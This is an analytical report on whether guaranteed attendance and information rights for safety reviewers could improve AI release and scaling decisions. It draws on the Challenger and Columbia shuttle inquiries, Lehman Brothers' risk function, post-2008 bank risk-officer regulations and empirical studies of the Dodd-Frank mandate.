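# Guaranteed attendance and information rights for safety reviewers in AI deployment decisions

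## What attendance and information rights are, and how they could change a decision

An attendance right is a guarantee, in law or contract, that a particular person may be present when an organisation makes a decision. An information right is a guarantee that the person receives the facts and papers behind the decision in time to use them. Such guarantees exist in banking, hospitals and on company boards. They now also matter to developers of artificial intelligence (AI). Some of these developers have safety reviewers, who are people or committees that judge whether an AI model is safe enough to train further, use internally or release. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, has had a Safety and Security Committee since 2024.

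Neither attendance rights nor information rights include a vote. The holder can affect a decision only by influencing the people who make it, so it is far from obvious that these rights change much. The losses of two American space shuttles, seventeen years apart, show what makes such influence difficult.

### Challenger and Columbia

The shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped past a rubber O-ring in a joint of one of the solid rocket boosters. The evening before, staff of NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, had held a teleconference with Morton Thiokol, which built them. Thiokol's engineers feared the effect of cold on the seals, and the company first advised against launching with the O-rings below 53 degrees Fahrenheit, their lowest temperature on any earlier flight. NASA staff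 challenged the advice. Thiokol's managers left the line for about half an hour, then returned and recommended launch.

In its report that June, the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that no one had thought to invite a safety representative to the call, although 34 people took part. The Mission Management Team, which made the key decisions during the countdown, had no safety representative either.

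The Commission believed that a working safety organisation could have prevented the accident, but its evidence suggests that inviting a safety representative to the call would not have been enough. Wiley Bunn, Marshall's director of reliability and quality assurance, testified that his staff had the data on O-ring damage but had never assembled it. The field joints had one anomaly in the first nine flights, then anomalies on more than half of the flights from the tenth onward. In 1983 NASA had also stopped requiring project offices to report flight safety problems and trends to the programme's managers, a change submitted by the safety director at Johnson Space Center. A safety representative on the call that evening might well have known less about the seals than the engineers who were already arguing about them.

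NASA's senior managers knew even less. After a seal was badly eroded in 1985, Marshall's booster manager, Lawrence Mulloy, imposed a launch constraint, a formal safety reason not to fly, and then waived it for six flights in a row. NASA's rules required his office to report the constraint to the programme level above, but it did not. The Presidential Commission concluded that the senior managers would very probably not have launched Challenger if they had known all the facts.

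By the time of the Columbia accident, safety staff had seats in NASA's mission meetings. Foam from the external fuel tank struck the orbiter's left wing during launch in January 2003, and Columbia broke up on re-entry sixteen days later, killing all seven astronauts. Safety staff sat with the engineers who analysed the strike, in the Mission Evaluation Room, and on the Mission Management Team, but they were "largely silent" throughout, according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003).

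The engineers wanted the military to photograph Columbia's wing in orbit. A manager in NASA's headquarters safety office raised the idea with two safety officials, one of them the highest-ranking in the agency. One replied that he had heard the strike was within past experience, and the other said he would defer to the shuttle's managers. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board recounts that neither took the idea further. NASA withdrew its request to the Department of Defense within 90 minutes of making it.

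The Board attributed this to the safety offices' weak position as well as to timidity. The shuttle programme paid for their services, so they depended on the people they oversaw for funding. They could either approve the programme's analysis or try to win an argument in a committee where "the other side almost always has more information and analytic capability."

Absence and silence therefore need different remedies. An attendance right would have put a safety officer on the Challenger call, but it would have added nothing for Columbia, where the safety officers were already in the room. Because both cases come from inquiries into disasters, they show how a safeguard can fail but not how often it does. The shuttle flew 87 missions between its return to service in 1988 and the loss of Columbia, and an inquiry into an accident cannot count the meetings at which a safety officer's presence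 helped.

### The ladder of rights

A reviewer's rights come in different strengths. From weakest to strongest:

1. Notice. The reviewer learns that a decision is coming, and when.
2. Papers. The reviewer receives the documents and data behind the proposal, early enough to study them.
3. Attendance. The reviewer may be in the room or on the call.
4. Speech. The chair must hear the reviewer before the meeting decides.
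5. Recorded objection. The minutes must carry the reviewer's dissent.
6. Escalation. The reviewer may take an objection over the decision-maker's head, usually to the board of directors.
7. Approval right. The decision cannot go ahead without the reviewer's consent.

The information right consists of notice and papers. A stronger right does not automatically include the weaker ones, so someone can attend a meeting without having seen any documents. On company boards, a person who can attend but not vote is called an observer, and what observers may read and say varies considerably.

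The Challenger record shows why reviewers might need more than the right to attend and speak. On the morning of the launch, ice covered parts of the pad, and Rockwell, the orbiter's contractor, worried that pieces of it would hit the vehicle. One Rockwell vice-president testified that he told the management team his company could not assure that it was safe to fly. Another said that Rockwell lacked the data to predict where the ice would go, and he assumed that the programme manager took this as a refusal to endorse the launch. The Commission's chairman suggested to him that NASA had probably thought Rockwell was satisfied. Everyone had spoken, but the two sides left the meeting with different ideas of Rockwell's position. This misunderstanding would have been much less likely to last if each contractor had been required to state "for" or "against" in the minutes.

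Escalation failed the same night. Marshall's deputy shuttle manager advised alerting Arnold Aldrich, the programme manager one level up. The deputy's superior, Stanley Reinartz, decided not to, as he confirmed to the Presidential Commission. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, kept arguing for delay after his company had changed its advice. NASA's managers told him that the matter was not his concern and that they would pass on his points in an advisory capacity. Reinartz and Mulloy then telephoned Aldrich around midnight but apparently did not mention the O-rings. A right of escalation is meant to let people take an objection to the next level without relying on the manager they are bypassing to pass it on.

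Mulloy needed nobody else's approval to waive a constraint that he had imposed himself. In 2002, a task force advising NASA proposed as a remedy that an independent safety function hold one of "three keys" needed to certify a flight, so that it could stop any launch. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board thought the scheme imperfect but agreed with its aim. It recommended a separate technical authority, funded from headquarters, with the sole power to grant waivers from technical standards. It also wanted that authority to verify launch readiness for itself. NASA's headquarters safety office already signed the certificate of flight readiness before Columbia flew, but a required signature is a weak check if the person signing has no analysis to compare with the programme's.

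### Voluntary seats and mandated ones

In a bank, these rights would naturally go to the risk function, the staff who assess the organisation's risks but do not run the business that takes them. The chief risk officer (CRO) heads it, and on many boards a risk committee of directors oversees risk. To be an effective check, a risk function must be separate from the business. At NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, the reliability director reported to the official who oversaw development of the shuttle hardware, and so worked for one of the people whose work he was meant to check. A risk function also needs enough staff. NASA's Chief Engineer, who had overall responsibility for safety, had a staff of 20, of whom one spent a quarter of his time on shuttle reliability and quality and another spent a tenth.

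A risk officer may attend a meeting because the chief executive chooses to invite her, or because a law or contract requires it. The two arrangements look the same until the chief executive wants to exclude her. The chief executive can end a voluntary arrangement by leaving her off the next invitation, but excluding her when her attendance is required breaches an obligation, and others may notice the breach.

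The Presidential Commission on the Challenger accident described NASA bodies of both sorts. An internal programme directive set up a Crew Safety Panel in 1974, and the panel met 24 times in its first four years or so. When its chairman retired in 1981, NASA merged it into another group that took on neither its members nor its functions. Congress, by contrast, created the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel by statute after the Apollo fire of 1967, and that panel was still operating at the time of the Challenger accident. But the statute did not ensure that the panel examined the right component, and the Commission found no sign that it had ever reviewed the design of the booster joint.

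The Commission asked for a new safety advisory panel that would include a representative of the safety organisation and cover launch criteria and flight readiness, among other things. It also faulted Marshall's managers for failing to provide "full and timely information" to the rest of the programme, in a passage that NASA's *Implementation of the Recommendations* repeats. That phrase is a fair short definition of what an information right should secure.

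### Release decisions and scaling decisions

For an AI developer, the decisions that matter most are release decisions and scaling decisions. A release decision makes a model available outside the company. A scaling decision starts, continues or resumes training a more capable model, or puts one to use inside the company.

These decisions differ in how easily a reviewer can find them. A release resembles a shuttle launch in that it has a date, a list of people who must be ready, and usually a meeting where someone approves it. A scaling decision can be more like the choice not to photograph Columbia's wing, which managers settled in a morning of phone calls and emails. Continuing a training run may need no meeting, because the run carries on unless somebody stops it. A right to attend meetings is of little use for decisions made without one.

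### A chain with four links

A simple model helps to compare the rights. Suppose a proposal contains a real danger. The reviewer averts it only if four things happen: the decision reaches a forum where the reviewer is present, the reviewer knows the relevant facts, the reviewer speaks up, and the decision-makers heed the warning. The chance of averting the danger is the product of the probabilities of these four events, each conditional on the earlier ones having happened.

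The figures below are illustrative. They are not estimates for any real organisation.

| Arrangement | Present | Knows | Speaks | Decision-makers heed | Chance of averting the danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guarantees | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.07 |
| Guaranteed attendance | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.11 |
| Guaranteed information only | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.13 |
| Guaranteed attendance and information | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.21 |

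Attendance alone raises the chance from 7% to 11%, and adding information raises it to 21%. The two rights strengthen each other, since guaranteed attendance adds about four percentage points when the reviewer is poorly informed and nearly eight when well informed.

Even perfect attendance and information would not affect the last two links, whether the reviewer speaks up and whether the objection is heeded, so on these figures the chance can never exceed 0.6 × 0.4, or 24%. To go further, an organisation has to improve those two links, and the upper rungs can help with this. If an approval right raised the last figure from 0.4 to 0.9, the chance would rise to 46%, though the reviewer would still have to be willing to say no.

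The "knows" link is easy to overrate, because a reviewer can receive papers without learning the facts. NASA's list of shuttle hazards had 5,396 entries, which the Columbia Board considered extremely hard to manage. Shortening the material also does damage. The engineers' briefing on the foam strike took 40 minutes when first presented, but only three minutes when presented to the Mission Management Team. One of their slides mentioned only in its last lines that the estimated debris was hundreds of times larger than anything in the test data. Delivering that slide on time would have met the letter of an information guarantee, even if the reviewer missed those lines.

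The model leaves out two opposing effects. People who know that an informed reviewer will attend may prepare better, run an extra test or drop a weak proposal before the meeting. The reviewer can help in this way without speaking, so the minutes won't show it. But proposers may also settle the decision beforehand or in a smaller group, so that the meeting the reviewer attends only confirms it. Shuttle managers had moved toward this kind of informal decision-making by 2003, though nothing suggests that they did so to avoid the safety staff. The Board described an informal chain of command that worked outside NASA's own rules, and the Mission Management Team met only five times during the sixteen-day flight, although the rules required daily meetings.

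The model also leaves out the harm done by false alarms, when reviewers object to a proposal that is in fact safe. It counts only the dangers averted, even though the harm from false alarms grows as the rights get stronger.

### Why a simple comparison misleads

Comparing organisations that have a risk officer in the room with those that do not would give real figures in place of invented ones, but it would not show the effect of a mandate, because companies that choose to appoint a risk officer already differ from the rest. Some are cautious and would have taken fewer risks anyway, which makes the officer look more effective than they are. Others appoint one because they have just had a scare or are about to enter a dangerous line of business, which makes the officer look useless or even harmful. This selection problem can therefore bias the comparison in either direction.

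The US Air Force has the Aerospace Corporation, a federally funded research centre, independently verify that its rockets are ready to launch. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board cited a failure rate of 2.9% for launches under this arrangement, compared with 14.6% in the commercial sector, and credited Aerospace's involvement with the difference. That involvement may explain some of the gap, but an organisation that pays for outside verification probably also pays for more testing and is more willing to accept a delay, and its rockets and payloads may differ too. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of what would happen if a law imposed the same verifier on a company that did not want one, which is the kind of company a mandate is meant for.

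A natural experiment gets closer by using a change in law or circumstance, in place of random assignment, to estimate an effect. Suppose a law requires a risk officer only at firms above a certain size. Researchers can compare how risk changed at firms just above that size with how it changed at similar firms just below it. If a risk score fell from 10 to 7 in the first group and from 10 to 8 in the second, the law's estimated effect is a fall of one point, the difference between the two drops. The method assumes that, without the law, risk would have changed by the same amount in both groups. The Dodd-Frank Act, the US financial reform of 2010, made such a comparison possible by requiring risk committees at larger banks.

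Natural experiments also have a weakness: organisations tend to make several reforms at once. After Challenger, NASA redesigned the booster joint, moved control of the shuttle programme to its Washington headquarters and founded a new safety office, all before the shuttle flew again in September 1988. The flight record alone cannot show how much of any later improvement came from giving safety staff a bigger role in the organisation.

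## Lehman Brothers and the rules written for bank risk officers after 2008

The investment bank Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy on 15 September 2008. By then its risk function employed about 450 people, and many in the industry rated it among the best. Madelyn Antoncic, Lehman's chief risk officer from 2004 to 2007, argued against much of the risk that the bank took on in her last year. After the crisis, regulators in the United States and Europe wrote rules to strengthen the position of chief risk officers.

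Anton Valukas, the bankruptcy examiner, reconstructed what happened from Lehman's emails, policy manuals and board papers, and from interviews with its executives and directors (*Report of Anton R. Valukas, Examiner*, 2010). The interviews deserve less weight than the documents because the witnesses spoke in 2009 and 2010, when they knew Lehman had failed and some had reputations to defend.

### What Lehman's documents show

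In 2006 Lehman began to put much more of its own money into commercial property, loans to heavily indebted companies and private equity, all of which are hard to sell in a downturn. Its net assets grew by 48% between the end of 2006 and early 2008. The main internal check on this growth was a "risk appetite" limit, the amount the firm was prepared to lose in a year from market movements, defaults and one-off events. Staff measured the firm's risk against this limit every day.

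Antoncic did not control the limit. According to Valukas, the finance department calculated it with some input from the risk staff, and the Executive Committee approved it. If a business line exceeded its share, the head of its division decided what to do after hearing the risk staff's advice. The written policy also let the chief risk officer temporarily permit such a breach.

Lehman's chief risk officer sat on the firm's Risk Committee, a management body despite its name, with the finance chief and the members of the Executive Committee. The committee had to consider any breach of the firm-wide limit.

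For the financial year that began in December 2006, Lehman raised the firm-wide limit from $2.3 billion to $3.3 billion. Antoncic had argued for $2.6 or $2.7 billion. Lehman also changed its calculation method, and the old method would have produced a figure several hundred million dollars lower.

In May 2007 Lehman committed to a joint purchase, worth about $22 billion, of Archstone, a company that owned more than 88,000 apartments. Lehman's share included $2.3 billion of "bridge equity", an ownership stake that it hoped to resell quickly. Lehman normally counted a deal in its risk figures as soon as it committed to it, but it left Archstone out for almost three months while risk managers looked for a stable way to measure it. With Archstone included, the firm would have been over its risk limit for much of the summer. Antoncic's seat on the Risk Committee was of little use while the committee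 was not discussing the excess, and the first written sign that the committee considered it dates from October, when it approved the excess temporarily.

Emails from late August show how loosely Lehman handled the limit. David Goldfarb, a senior executive, wrote that he thought they had already raised it. Antoncic answered that they "did not close the loop on this", because revenue might slow and the firm could then bear less risk. Lehman raised the limit to $3.5 billion ten days later. In January 2008 it raised the limit again, to $4 billion, and backdated the increase to 3 December, so that no firm-wide breach since that date counted any longer. The examiner's financial advisers calculated that the limit would have been about $2.5 billion under the previous year's assumptions.

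In 2006, Goldfarb's job combined strategic partnerships, principal investing (investing the firm's own money) and risk. The examiner testified to the House Financial Services Committee in 2010 that Lehman's risk function reported to the head of a business line in 2006 and 2007, not directly to senior management. Two weeks before the bankruptcy, Lehman's head of credit risk wrote in an email that the function had "lacked sufficient authority within the Firm."

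### What witnesses remembered

Antoncic and Alex Kirk, who ran the credit business, told the examiner they had wanted to keep a limit on the size of any single loan deal. They said the chief executive, Richard Fuld, overruled them, along with Lehman's president and its head of investment banking. An internal spreadsheet from July 2007 broadly supports their account, listing about 30 deals above the limit's loss threshold. Antoncic also recalled warning Goldfarb and another executive, Steven Berkenfeld, that Lehman's exposure to these loans was getting too large. When Berkenfeld said he liked all the deals, she told him he could like one or another, but not all of them at once.

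Risk managers said they had minimal input into the Archstone decision. Antoncic knew the deal was coming, because a colleague emailed her about it on 7 May, three weeks before the public announcement. The colleague said that the finance chief, Christopher O'Meara, was worried about the size of the property business. But Antoncic told the examiner that she had not known the bridge equity was missing from the firm's risk figures, and that she "hit the roof" when she found out. If she remembered this correctly, the head of the risk function did not know a basic fact about one of the firm's largest risks, although her own staff did.

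She was not always consistent about how firm the limit was. Valukas notes that in July 2007 she and a colleague described it to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), Lehman's main regulator, as a hard limit. In 2009 she told him that it was not "written in stone" and that breaches caused by volatile markets were allowable. Other witnesses also disagreed about this, and some regarded the limit as only a guideline.

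*FCIC staff audiotape of interview with Madelyn Antoncic, Lehman Brothers* records her own account. It is in the archive of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to investigate the crisis. The commission's 2011 final report quotes her as saying that senior people pushed so hard that "the wheels started to come off." It adds that Lehman moved her to a policy job dealing with regulators. O'Meara took over as chief risk officer.

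Antoncic's change of job is well established, but the reason for it is less certain. Press reports before the bankruptcy said that Lehman had removed both Antoncic and Michael Gelband, the head of its fixed income division, for opposing the build-up of risky investments. Lehman's internal talking points from May 2007 partly support this account of Gelband's removal, as they mention "philosophical differences" with Fuld and the president over how to grow. The explanation for Antoncic's move relies more on press reports and memory.

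The directors' answers to the examiner suggest that a warning from her to the board might have changed nothing, although directors facing possible lawsuits had reason to play down what they had missed. Management had given them an incomplete picture. In September 2007 it told their finance and risk committee that Lehman was within its limit, which was true of the August average, but on the day of the meeting the firm was $97 million over. Directors generally said they would have liked to hear about serious and lasting breaches but would not necessarily have acted, and they had all agreed with the growth strategy.

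The examiner found no claims worth pursuing against Lehman's officers or directors over risk management. Lehman had set its risk limits itself, and the law allowed management to exceed them.

Britain had a similar case at HBOS, a bank rescued in 2008. Paul Moore, its head of regulatory risk until 2005, told a parliamentary committee in 2009 that he had warned the board about reckless growth and that the chief executive, James Crosby, had dismissed him for it. Crosby denied the allegations, and the bank replied that KPMG had investigated them in 2005 and found no merit in them. Moore objected that KPMG was the bank's own auditor. In 2013 the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards strongly criticised HBOS's weak risk function, which supports Moore's general complaint more than it supports his account of the dismissal.

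### The American rules

Section 165(h) of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required the Federal Reserve to make larger listed bank holding companies (companies that own banks) set up a risk committee of the board of directors. The committee must oversee "enterprise-wide risk management practices" and include "at least 1 risk management expert". The section gives no rights to a chief risk officer.

The Federal Reserve added the requirement for a chief risk officer in Regulation YY, adopted in 2014. Under section 252.33, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2023), the officer must report directly to both the chief executive and the risk committee. The officer must tell the committee about "risk-management deficiencies and emerging risks", and the officer's pay must be consistent with giving an objective assessment of risk. Under the same section, the committee must report directly to the board, deal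 only with risk, and review reports from the chief risk officer at least quarterly, according to the Code of Federal Regulations (2017).

The regulation gives the risk officer a fairly strong right, regular access to the board without going through the business lines, but it omits some more basic ones. It doesn't entitle her to see the papers for a particular deal or to attend the meeting that approves it. It also doesn't require the board's consent before the bank dismisses her.

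Lehman went from a non-binding offer for Archstone to a public announcement in 27 days, so a quarterly report could have missed the whole decision. A risk officer who wanted to stop it would have needed to know about it and ask for a special hearing.

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, went further in its 2014 "heightened standards." These are guidelines in Appendix D to 12 CFR part 30, but the OCC can require a bank that falls short to submit a plan for meeting them, and can then enforce that plan. They give the head of risk "unrestricted access" to the board and its committees. The board or its risk committee must approve that person's appointment, removal and pay. No executive of a business that takes risks may oversee the risk function, a rule that Lehman's reporting line would have broken.

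The OCC standards also require the risk function to tell the board, or its risk committee, about significant cases in which the function and the chief executive assess a risk differently. Risk officers should find it easier to speak up when the rules require them to report the disagreement. But the standards don't require the officer to be in the meeting where management decides, and the board may learn of the disagreement only after the bank has signed the deal.

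A loss at JPMorgan Chase in 2012, before either set of rules was final, had already shown that having a risk committee and a chief risk officer was not enough. Bank Director's *Do Risk Committees and Chief Risk Officers Make Banks Safer* pointed out that the bank had both when its London-based investment office lost $6 billion. The office also had its own chief risk officer. Jamie Dimon, the chief executive, told the Senate that the office had misinformed senior management, a problem that a reporting line alone does not fix.

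### Which American banks the rules cover

Congress originally set the threshold for a risk committee at $10 billion in assets, and the Federal Reserve's rule set the threshold for a chief risk officer at $50 billion.

In May 2018 Congress raised the committee threshold to $50 billion. The Federal Reserve changed its regulation to match in 2019 and created a separate tier for companies with $50 billion to $100 billion. In the Code of Federal Regulations (2023), the rules on the chief risk officer's pay and reporting line are worded the same for this tier as for larger companies. The 2018 law therefore freed listed companies with between $10 billion and $50 billion from the committee requirement but did not change the size at which a company needs a chief risk officer.

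In August 2026, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Risk Committee Requirement for Foreign Banking Organizations* still had a tier from $50 billion to $100 billion, the counterpart of the one for American companies. The OCC standards also started at $50 billion, but in December 2025 the agency proposed raising that threshold to $700 billion, which would leave only the very largest banks covered.

Neither set of rules would have applied to Lehman as it stood in 2007, because it was an investment bank and its parent was not a bank holding company.

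### The European rules and the Basel principles

European law deals more directly with the decision itself. Article 76 of the EU's Capital Requirements Directive, which member states write into national law, requires the risk function to be "actively involved" in "all material risk management decisions". The function must be independent of the business and able to report directly to the directors who oversee the executives. A bank cannot remove its head of risk without those directors' prior approval. An amendment that applies from January 2026 extends this protection to the heads of compliance and internal audit.

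The European Banking Authority, the EU agency that writes common standards for bank supervisors, says in its 2021 guidelines on internal governance that the risk function should assess major changes and exceptional transactions and report its findings to the management body "before a decision is taken". The head of risk should be able to challenge decisions by managers and by the management body, and the grounds for any objection "should be formally documented". The agency began revising the guidelines in August 2025.

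The guidelines also mention a veto but do not require one. A bank that lets its head of risk block decisions below the level of the management body should define the veto's scope and how the business can appeal.

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which brings together supervisors from the main financial centres, published its *Corporate governance principles for banks* in 2015. The principles have no legal force of their own, but they contain the plainest information right of the group. Under them, the chief risk officer should have access to "any information necessary" for the job. The officer should also be able to meet the board or its risk committee without executive directors present, and should take part in key decisions such as strategic planning and new products. Dismissing the officer should require approval from the board or its risk committee, and the bank should announce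 the dismissal publicly and discuss the reasons with its supervisor.

| Rule | Reporting line and access to the board | Information | Dismissal | Recorded objection | Veto | Part in the decision itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dodd-Frank, section 165(h) | Risk committee required; no rights for an officer | None | None | None | None | None |
| Regulation YY | Reports to chief executive and risk committee | Officer reports to committee at least quarterly; no right to deal papers | Pay rule only | None | None | None |
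| OCC standards | Unrestricted access to board | No specific right to deal papers | Board or risk committee approves | Major disagreements go to the board | None | None |
| EU directive, Article 76 | Direct access to supervising directors | Function must identify and report all material risks | Supervising directors approve first | None | None | Active involvement |
| European Banking Authority guidelines | Direct access to management body | Access to every business line that creates risk | As in the directive | Grounds documented | Optional | Findings due before major decisions |
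| Basel principles | Direct access, including without executives | Any information necessary | Board or risk committee approves; bank announces it | None | None | Takes part in key decisions |

The American rules require banks to have a risk officer, set the officer's reporting line and, at national banks, provide some protection from dismissal. They don't give the officer a right to attend the meetings where managers make decisions. The European rules require the officer to be involved in the decision, though a bank could comply by obtaining a written opinion without including the officer in the meeting. None of the six requires banks to give the risk officer a veto.

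If the European guidelines had applied to Lehman, its risk staff would have been expected to analyse the Archstone deal before the firm committed to it. That would have been a real change, because the examiner found that management had no quantitative analysis of the exposure in advance. A documented objection would also have recorded Antoncic's position at the time, which now has to be established largely from interviews held two years later.

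Protection from dismissal might have helped her less. Fuld would have needed the directors' permission to move her, and she would have had a chance to tell them why she thought he wanted to. But these directors had agreed that Lehman needed to take more risk to compete, and they could simply have approved the move.

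## Whether the Dodd-Frank mandate lowered bank risk

American banks gave their risk staff very different amounts of power before the financial crisis, and those with stronger risk functions fared better in it. The Dodd-Frank Act later forced some banks to set up a risk committee or appoint a chief risk officer (CRO). Most of the evidence from those banks shows no fall in risk, although the samples are too small to rule out a modest one.

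### Banks that chose strong risk functions

Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, scored the risk functions of 72 listed bank holding companies, which together held 78% of the American banking system's assets at the end of 2007. From company filings for 1994 to 2009, they recorded six things:

- whether the company had a CRO or an equivalent officer
- whether that officer was an executive
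- whether the officer was among the five best-paid people in the company
- how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's
- whether the board committee that oversaw risk had an independent director with experience in finance
- whether that committee met more often than average

A single index combines the six items. None of them records whether the officer attended the meetings where the bank approved deals, so the index measures the officer's standing and the board's attention more than the officer's access to decisions.

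The main outcome was tail risk, the average fall in a bank's share price on the worst 5% of trading days in a year. Across the sample it was 4.7%. A score one standard deviation higher in 2005 and 2006 went with about 11% lower tail risk in 2007 and 2008. Banks with higher scores also had fewer bad loans and higher profits. Higher scores still went with better share returns and lower tail risk in the crisis when the sample included ten investment firms, among them Lehman Brothers.

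Over the longer period from 1995 to 2010, the same difference in score was associated with 5.4% to 13.2% lower tail risk, depending on the method. For the average bank, that would mean losing 4.1% to 4.4% on a very bad day instead of 4.7%.

The 13.2% figure comes from comparing each bank with itself over time, which removes lasting differences between banks, such as a cautious culture. But after a scare, a bank may cut its risks and promote its CRO in the same year. Ellul and Yerramilli think this probably happens, and that strong risk functions also restrain traders and executives. They tried to isolate the effect of that restraint by predicting each bank's score from how much other banks of similar size had strengthened their risk functions after the Russian financial crisis of 1998. The results held, but Congress also loosened the limits on banks' activities in 1999, and banks of similar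 size may have changed their business in similar ways.

The same research found that banks hit hardest in 1998 had weaker risk functions in the following decade and did not strengthen them more than other banks did. This is a reasonable argument for a mandate, since the banks that most need a strong risk function may not build one on their own. It is also a reason to doubt that these banks would give a mandated officer much influence.

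Ellul and Yerramilli separated the CRO's relative pay from the quality of the board's oversight and found that the lower tail risk and fewer bad loans during the crisis were mainly associated with better board oversight. When they compared each bank with itself over the longer period, neither measure was significantly associated with tail risk. By 2008 every bank in the sample had a CRO under their broad definition, so having one could no longer explain why some banks were safer than others.

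*Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis* (Aebi, Sabato and Schmid, 2012) examined whether the chief risk officer's (CRO's) reporting line affected shareholder returns from July 2007 to December 2008. Among 372 American banks, neither having a CRO on the executive board nor having a dedicated risk committee made a significant difference to returns.

Data on reporting lines were available for only 85 banks, most of them larger. Compared with banks with neither reporting line, returns were about 24 percentage points higher where the CRO reported to the board and about 28 points lower where the CRO reported to the chief executive, after adjusting for size, capital and other characteristics. These differences are very large, given that the average bank among the 85 lost 26%.

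The reported effects are probably overstated. Only seven of the banks had a chief risk officer (CRO) who reported to the board, and only six had one who reported to the chief executive, so one or two unusual banks could have changed the result. Aebi and colleagues also acknowledge that they had no valid way to rule out other differences between the banks as the cause. The American regulation later required CROs to report to both the chief executive and the risk committee, so even a reliable version of this finding would not show how well that rule works.

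In their sample of 85, having a risk committee was associated with returns 31 points lower, but each meeting per year was associated with returns nearly 5 points higher. On those estimates, a committee had to meet six or seven times a year to offset the lower returns, and the average one met about four times. Some banks probably set up committees for show, and the number of meetings helps to identify them. It seems unlikely that the committees that rarely met were themselves harming the banks.

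### How economists tested the mandate

*Impact of risk oversight functions on bank risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2024) uses the Dodd-Frank Act to reduce the selection problem in studies of voluntary arrangements. Its main method is difference-in-differences, the comparison of changes in risk illustrated earlier with two groups of firms.

The study started with banks large enough for the law to cover. It compared banks that had no risk committee when Dodd-Frank became law in July 2010, and so had to create one, with banks that already had one. If a committee makes a bank safer, risk should have fallen further at the banks that had to create one. The study made the same comparison for chief risk officers (CROs).

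In simplified form, they estimated this equation:

Risk = β₀ + β₁ × Forced + β₂ × After + β₃ × (Forced × After) + other factors

"Forced" equals 1 for a bank that lacked the committee or officer in 2010, and "After" equals 1 for the years after the change. The key coefficient, β₃, is the extra change in risk at the forced banks. A negative β₃ would mean that the mandate lowered risk.

Banks had until 2015 to comply, so the study left out the years between the law's passage and the creation of each bank's committee. For a bank that created its committee in 2012, for example, it used data up to 2010 and from 2013 onward.

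The study's other method, regression discontinuity, uses the size threshold in the law. A bank with $11 billion in assets is much like one with $9 billion, but only the larger bank had to have a risk committee. If committees reduce risk, it should drop abruptly at $10 billion. The test for such a drop covered banks with between $3 billion and $17 billion in assets. There were too few banks near the $50 billion threshold to run the same test for CROs.

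They used data from 2005 to 2018 and five measures of risk:

- the volatility of the bank's daily share returns
- tail risk
- an estimate of the bank's chance of default
- its use of derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate
- its share of loans that borrowers were not repaying

### What they found

*What Dodd-Frank Tells Us About the Impact of Risk Oversight Functions*, a post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, summarises 120 estimates produced with different combinations of methods and measures. Risk was significantly lower in 3% of the estimates, significantly higher in 14%, and not significantly different in the other 83%. The post concludes that the mandated committees and officers had no significant causal impact on risk.

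If the mandate had no effect and the significance threshold was the usual 5%, about 2.5% of estimates would be significant in each direction by chance. The 3% showing lower risk is close to that. The 14% showing higher risk is above it, but the 120 estimates reuse the same banks, so one peculiarity in the data can affect many of them.

An earlier version, *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019), covers 2005 to 2015 and gives the size of each group. The results below are for share-price volatility, its main measure of bank risk.

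| Test | Banks forced to adopt | Comparison banks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk committee, difference-in-differences | 14 | 38 that already had one | No significant effect |
| CRO, difference-in-differences | 4 | 19 that already had one | Higher risk, but not significant without 2008 and 2009 |
| Risk committee, discontinuity at $10 billion | Banks with $10 billion to $17 billion | Banks with $3 billion to $10 billion and no committee | No significant effect |
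| CRO, discontinuity at $50 billion | 1 | 2 | Too few banks to test |

Volatility at the four banks that had to appoint a CRO rose, relative to the comparison banks, by 23% of the median. But the method requires the two groups to have been on similar paths before the law, and they were not. During the crisis, risk rose more at the banks that already had a CRO or a committee, so it had more room to fall afterward. That alone could make the four banks look worse by comparison. With 2008 and 2009 excluded, the relative increase was no longer statistically significant.

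### How much the null result can tell us

With so few banks, the study could easily miss a real benefit. The smallest effect that a simple comparison of two groups has an 80% chance of detecting, at the 5% significance level, is roughly:

2.8 × σ × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of banks in the two groups, and σ is the standard deviation of the change in risk across banks. The formula gives about 0.9σ for the committee comparison, with 14 and 38 banks, and about 1.5σ for the CRO comparison, with 4 and 19 banks.

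If σ were 20% of the average level of risk, a figure chosen only for illustration, the committee comparison could reliably detect a change of at least about 18%, and the CRO comparison a change of at least about 31%. Adjusting for other bank characteristics might make somewhat smaller changes detectable. But Ellul and Yerramilli's long-run estimates were only 5% to 13%, for a fairly large difference in the strength of the whole risk function. A mandate could have had an effect of that size without these comparisons detecting it. Later data would help only a little, because extra years mostly add observations of the same banks.

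Dodd-Frank's other reforms also make the mandate's effect hard to isolate. The law restricted banks' trading and subjected them to stress tests, which estimate their losses in a severe downturn. Balasubramanyan and colleagues found that risk fell substantially after 2010 in both groups. Both had to follow the law, but comparing them removes the effect of its other rules only if those rules affected both groups equally. That is doubtful because larger banks tend to have stronger risk functions, so the comparison group probably contained more of the very large banks that faced the strictest rules. If those rules lowered risk, the comparison would understate the benefit of a new committee.

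The discontinuity test has a similar weakness. Dodd-Frank applied other requirements at the same $10 billion threshold, including annual stress tests and a cap on debit card fees, so a difference in risk between banks above and below it may not be due to the committee requirement.

The way the study identified CROs also limits its conclusions. The 2019 version counted a bank as having a CRO if an executive's title contained the word "risk". Public filings did not show whether that person had the reporting lines that the regulation required. For committees, the filings showed whether the committee was separate, had an independent chair and met at least quarterly, but not whether its members understood risk management.

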